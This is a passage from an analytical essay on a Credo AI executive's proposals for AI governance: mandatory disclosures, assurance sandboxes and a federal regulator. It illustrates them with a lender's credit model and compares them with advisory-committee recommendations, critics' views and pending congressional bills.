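| Disclosures along the whole supply chain | AI developers, companies that build on their models, and companies that use the results | Documents on models, data and risks, plus the percentage of investment that goes into AI safety and governance |
| Tests specific to each use | Assessors, after consulting the organisation that built the system | Regular, public results on measures that suit the use |
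| A risk taxonomy | The Department of Commerce, with more resources | A shared list of risks for developers and users |
| Industry-driven, consensus-led standards | Companies and standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE, along with NIST | Tests and benchmarks that work across countries |
| AI assurance sandboxes | Companies and regulators | Better transparency methods and a grace period for new rules |
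| A federal AI body | Congress | An independent agency or Cabinet-level post that can regulate AI |

### How the proposals would affect a lender

A lender might buy another company's model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. One of Singh's examples in 2022 was an AI system that had given a woman a much lower credit limit than her husband, although they had the same address and a joint income.

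Under the disclosure proposal, the developer would give the lender a model card and a data card. The data card might show that the developer trained the model mainly on data from people with long credit histories. A lender with many first-time borrowers would know from this that the developer's accuracy figures may not hold for its customers. Before using the model, the lender would write an impact assessment covering the model's performance, fairness and risks. Singh imagined every AI system coming with such a "report card".

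Singh had explained in 2022 that companies rarely publish this kind of information because they don't know how their results compare with their competitors', or whether outsiders would consider them good or bad. She proposed making reporting compulsory first, so that policymakers could compare the reports, work out benchmarks and eventually set enforceable standards. This order lets reporting begin before everyone agrees on what a fair loan model is. However, if every developer chooses its own measures, the lender still can't compare two models, and the benchmarks may never emerge.

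Singh called it "essential to mandate" reporting that includes the percentage invested in safety, but she did not say what counts as safety or what it should be a percentage of. A developer could raise its figure by relabelling work it already does. Even if the figure were honest, the lender would learn little from it about whether this particular model is safe.

The lender would also test the model on its own applicants, starting with whether it approves men and women at similar rates, which is the comparison Singh preferred for loans. It should then check how often the model rejects people who would have repaid and how often it approves people who don't repay.

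Singh made a similar distinction in 2022. For a medical system, the worse mistake is telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, while for a phone's face recognition it is unlocking for a stranger. In lending, wrongful refusals hurt applicants but bad loans hurt the lender, so the lender has a reason to watch bad loans more closely. It also has better data on bad loans, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

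It matters who chooses the tests. Singh said the organisation that builds a system "should be consulted" about what performance is acceptable. Developers know their systems best, but consulting them also gives them a say in the standard their systems must meet.

The Commerce Department's taxonomy would help the lender decide which risks to look for. Singh wanted the government to expand existing work at NIST and at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency. But a list of risks does not establish how much risk is acceptable for the lender. A new administration can also change the list quickly, as the White House's 2025 instruction to take diversity, equity and inclusion out of NIST's framework shows.

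Shared standards could fill some of the gap by setting out how to run a test and what result to aim for. Singh wanted them to allow for smaller companies' limited resources. But agreeing on them takes time, and a large bank can send far more people to standards meetings than a small lender or a consumer group can.

Finally, Singh has proposed AI assurance sandboxes, where companies could try out changes in a controlled setting and get feedback from the regulator without facing immediate penalties for what Singh called "initial (and inevitable) missteps". For example, a lender could use one if a new regulation required it to explain every refusal and its system couldn't yet do so.

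Singh did not say how long the grace period would last, who could enter a sandbox, or whether the lender could keep making real decisions while in one. If it could, its mistakes would harm applicants. Testing on past applications would avoid most of that harm, and a fixed end date would stop the grace period from becoming a permanent exemption.

A year later, on Pioneers of AI, Singh described a sandbox for testing the rules themselves. Under "adaptive policymaking", a government would try a policy, see how it worked and revise it, much as software companies release new versions. She said she was testing the idea at the state and local level. This approach could catch bad rules early, but frequent changes would bring back some of the "guesswork" she wanted standards to remove from compliance.

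### Singh's call for a federal regulator

Singh agreed that existing agencies should have their own AI experts, so a lender, for example, could still answer to financial regulators. But she doubted that separate agencies could provide all the "proactive guardrails" needed, especially for generative AI. So she saw value in a new body that would oversee spending on research and development, coordinate a national strategy and regulate AI, including foundation models. She expected it to help produce "mandatory requirements for industry".

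This goes well beyond voluntary cooperation with NIST, because a regulator could require companies to run a test and act on the result.

The proposal leaves important choices open. An independent agency would have some protection from the president, who can dismiss a Cabinet member at will. Singh did not say whether the body could license models, fine companies or block a release. Giving one body both jobs is also risky, because officials who oversee AI investment may be reluctant to restrict projects they have supported.

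### The advisory committee's recommendations

In its *Recommendations* of October 2023, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), on which Singh sat, proposed a rapid response team led by the Commerce Department. The team would catalogue AI incidents, test models and help companies develop methods such as red-teaming and sandboxes. The committee welcomed companies' voluntary commitments but wrote that "piecemeal" measures could not replace a proper institution.

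In its December *Recommendation* (2023), NAIAC wanted the AI Safety Institute to have enough money for full-time researchers and computing power, and pointed out that Britain had announced an initial £100 million for its own institute. The committee valued the voluntary work of consortium members but did not want sensitive or critical projects to depend on them alone. It argued that the institute, as part of a neutral government agency, should lead that work. On this view, a company like Credo AI could contribute to the research but should not control it. The committee also suggested exploring a "safe harbor" or "test bed" where organisations could share information about tests and failures.

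In March 2024 the committee heard two panels of experts on AI safety. Two months later, NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) urged the institute to treat safety as a broad field that covers near-term and long-term risks, technical failures and effects on society. It also called for covering harm from the most advanced models and from simple decision systems, which would include the lender's model.

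The committee cited research showing that 86 per cent of generative AI evaluations looked at what a system could do, rather than how people used it or how it affected society. It asked the government to fund more work on use and social effects. The government has since narrowed its focus, and the consortium's name no longer includes the word "safety".

The committee credits six contributors for the May 2024 text, and Singh is not among them. A quorum of members approved it, but that doesn't show whether she took part or how she voted. Nor is it clear who influenced whom where the text overlaps with her proposals, such as sandboxes.

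### A change of position or of emphasis?

In September 2025 Singh said that America could not compete with China unless businesses and consumers trusted its approach to AI safety. According to Axios' *Credo AI CEO says U.S. needs safety standards to win AI race*, she also argued that stronger governance, meaning understanding risks and following a company's policies and standards, is different from more regulation. She called President Trump's AI Action Plan a good start but wanted the industry to invest more in risk assessment.

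She had been warmer about the plan a month earlier. Singh and Ray (2025), in *America's AI Action Plan*, praised the White House and wrote that the plan reflected Credo AI's recommendations on standards, evaluation and several other subjects. They did not quote those recommendations. NITRD, a federal research office that helped run the consultation on the plan, lists 10,068 responses, so many others may have made the same recommendations.

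In their post, Singh and Ray did not ask for mandatory disclosure or a federal regulator. They mentioned that NIST would revise its framework but did not say what the White House wanted removed. They also did not discuss bias, which had taken up much of Singh's House testimony. Someone who read only this post might think Singh had changed her mind about regulation.

Her earlier statements suggest a change of emphasis instead. She was already making the argument about competition in 2022, when she told the House subcommittee that responsible AI gave countries an advantage. She also called the idea that regulation would drive American companies abroad "a false premise". On Pioneers of AI, recorded before Trump returned to office, she criticised companies that put off governance because no regulation required it, but she also said that "voluntary commitments don't work". She evidently thought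 that companies should start governing their AI before the law required it, and that the law should also hold them to account.

Singh seems not to have publicly withdrawn her proposal for a regulator, but her 2025 statements give little sign that she once asked for a new agency. The proposal's absence from the Axios article is weak evidence that she has dropped it, because the article is short and mostly paraphrases her. Its absence from the long August post is stronger evidence, since she co-wrote the post and could choose what to include.

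The argument about trust also needs better evidence. Singh and Ray cite a survey in which 32 per cent of American adults said they trusted AI, compared with 50 to 77 per cent in Asia-Pacific countries. The figures suggest that Americans are wary, but they don't show that better governance would reassure them or that distrust is causing the United States to lose its lead.

Credo AI does not return to the proposal in its later statements either. After an executive order aimed at state AI laws, the company offered in *White House Executive Order Signals an Effort* (2025) to help the administration and Congress define a national framework. In *Addressing AI Trust by Moving from the Frontier to the Ecosystem* (2026), its global policy director argued that some of the most durable arrangements may come from existing regulators in fields such as health, insurance and finance. That view fits poorly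 with the 2023 proposal for a new body, but it is the director's and not necessarily Singh's. Credo AI does not appear to have published a formal submission to NIST or CAISI since Gamboa's comments of June 2024.

### Industry's knowledge and industry's interests

The best reason to involve industry is that companies know how AI works in practice. A lender knows who applies for its loans, when its staff overrule the model and which refusals lead to complaints. A rule written without that knowledge might require data that no lender has. On Pioneers of AI, Singh said that industry should tell policymakers which guardrails are realistic. In a *Member Spotlight* interview (2026) for CHAI, a coalition that develops standards for AI in healthcare, she said that no organisation could define "good" on its own. These arguments strongly support listening to companies, but they give less support to letting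 companies lead.

Singh's company would also gain from much of what she recommends. If every lender had to document its models, many would buy software to do it. In the Senate statement, she called for mandatory disclosures, then described Credo AI's "AI Trust Reports" as one way to provide them. Singh and Ray matched parts of the Action Plan to features of the company's platform and invited readers to get in touch. In the CHAI interview, Singh said the coalition develops standards and Credo AI "operationalizes them". In September 2026 Credo AI announced that it was adding AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to its platform.

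A proposal can be sound even if the person making it has a commercial interest in it, just as audits benefit investors even though accountants earn money from them. But when there is such an interest, people who don't share it should decide what counts as compliance.

Critics also worry that industry has too much influence over the standards themselves. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Tech Policy Press), Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society, describes a NIST workshop held in November 2023 to plan the institute's work. She asked for every working group to address bias and discrimination. Instead, she writes, a proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security. She argues that industry's dominance at CAISI and the administration's disregard for academia and civil society make successful collaboration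 hard to imagine. Universities and non-profits can still join the consortium, so the problem she describes is more about influence than membership. She does not mention Singh or Credo AI.

Other critics want firmer limits on companies' role. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked for binding safety standards set by government and mandatory, independent audits. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, criticise political and industry leaders for swinging between self-regulation and strict approval before release. They want civil society and the people AI affects to have a voice in the rules.

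Singh's call for enforcement, together with the 2023 proposal for a regulator, is her best reply to the charge that she simply wants companies to police themselves. On Pioneers of AI, she said that industry and government should hold private companies, "especially big tech", to the guardrails they agree on.

It does not answer Oduro's complaint, because the Senate statement gives borrowers, or groups that represent them, no role in choosing the tests for a loan model. When Singh described her ideal partners in the CHAI interview, she named builders, policymakers, healthcare providers and standards organisations, but not patients. Enforcement does not resolve the conflict of interest either, since binding rules would probably bring Credo AI more customers than voluntary ones.

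### A federal AI regulator in Congress

Congress has not created the body that Singh proposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) counts three serious proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced models. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, whereas Singh had suggested an independent agency or a Cabinet-level post.

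| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, liability for developers and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

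The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

Representative Sam Liccardo wants CAISI to define the best safety practices for particular kinds of risk. Models that meet them would be protected from liability under state law. He calls this a "safe harbor", the term Singh used for her sandboxes, but hers were meant to give companies time to reach a standard rather than to protect models that already meet one.

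None of these proposals has become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A new Congress begins in January 2027, and its members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The three frontier bills would probably do little for the lender, whose model is far from the most advanced. The regulator Singh proposed would have had authority over AI in general. Without such a regulator, the lender has to rely on existing financial regulators and voluntary standards, including any the consortium produces.
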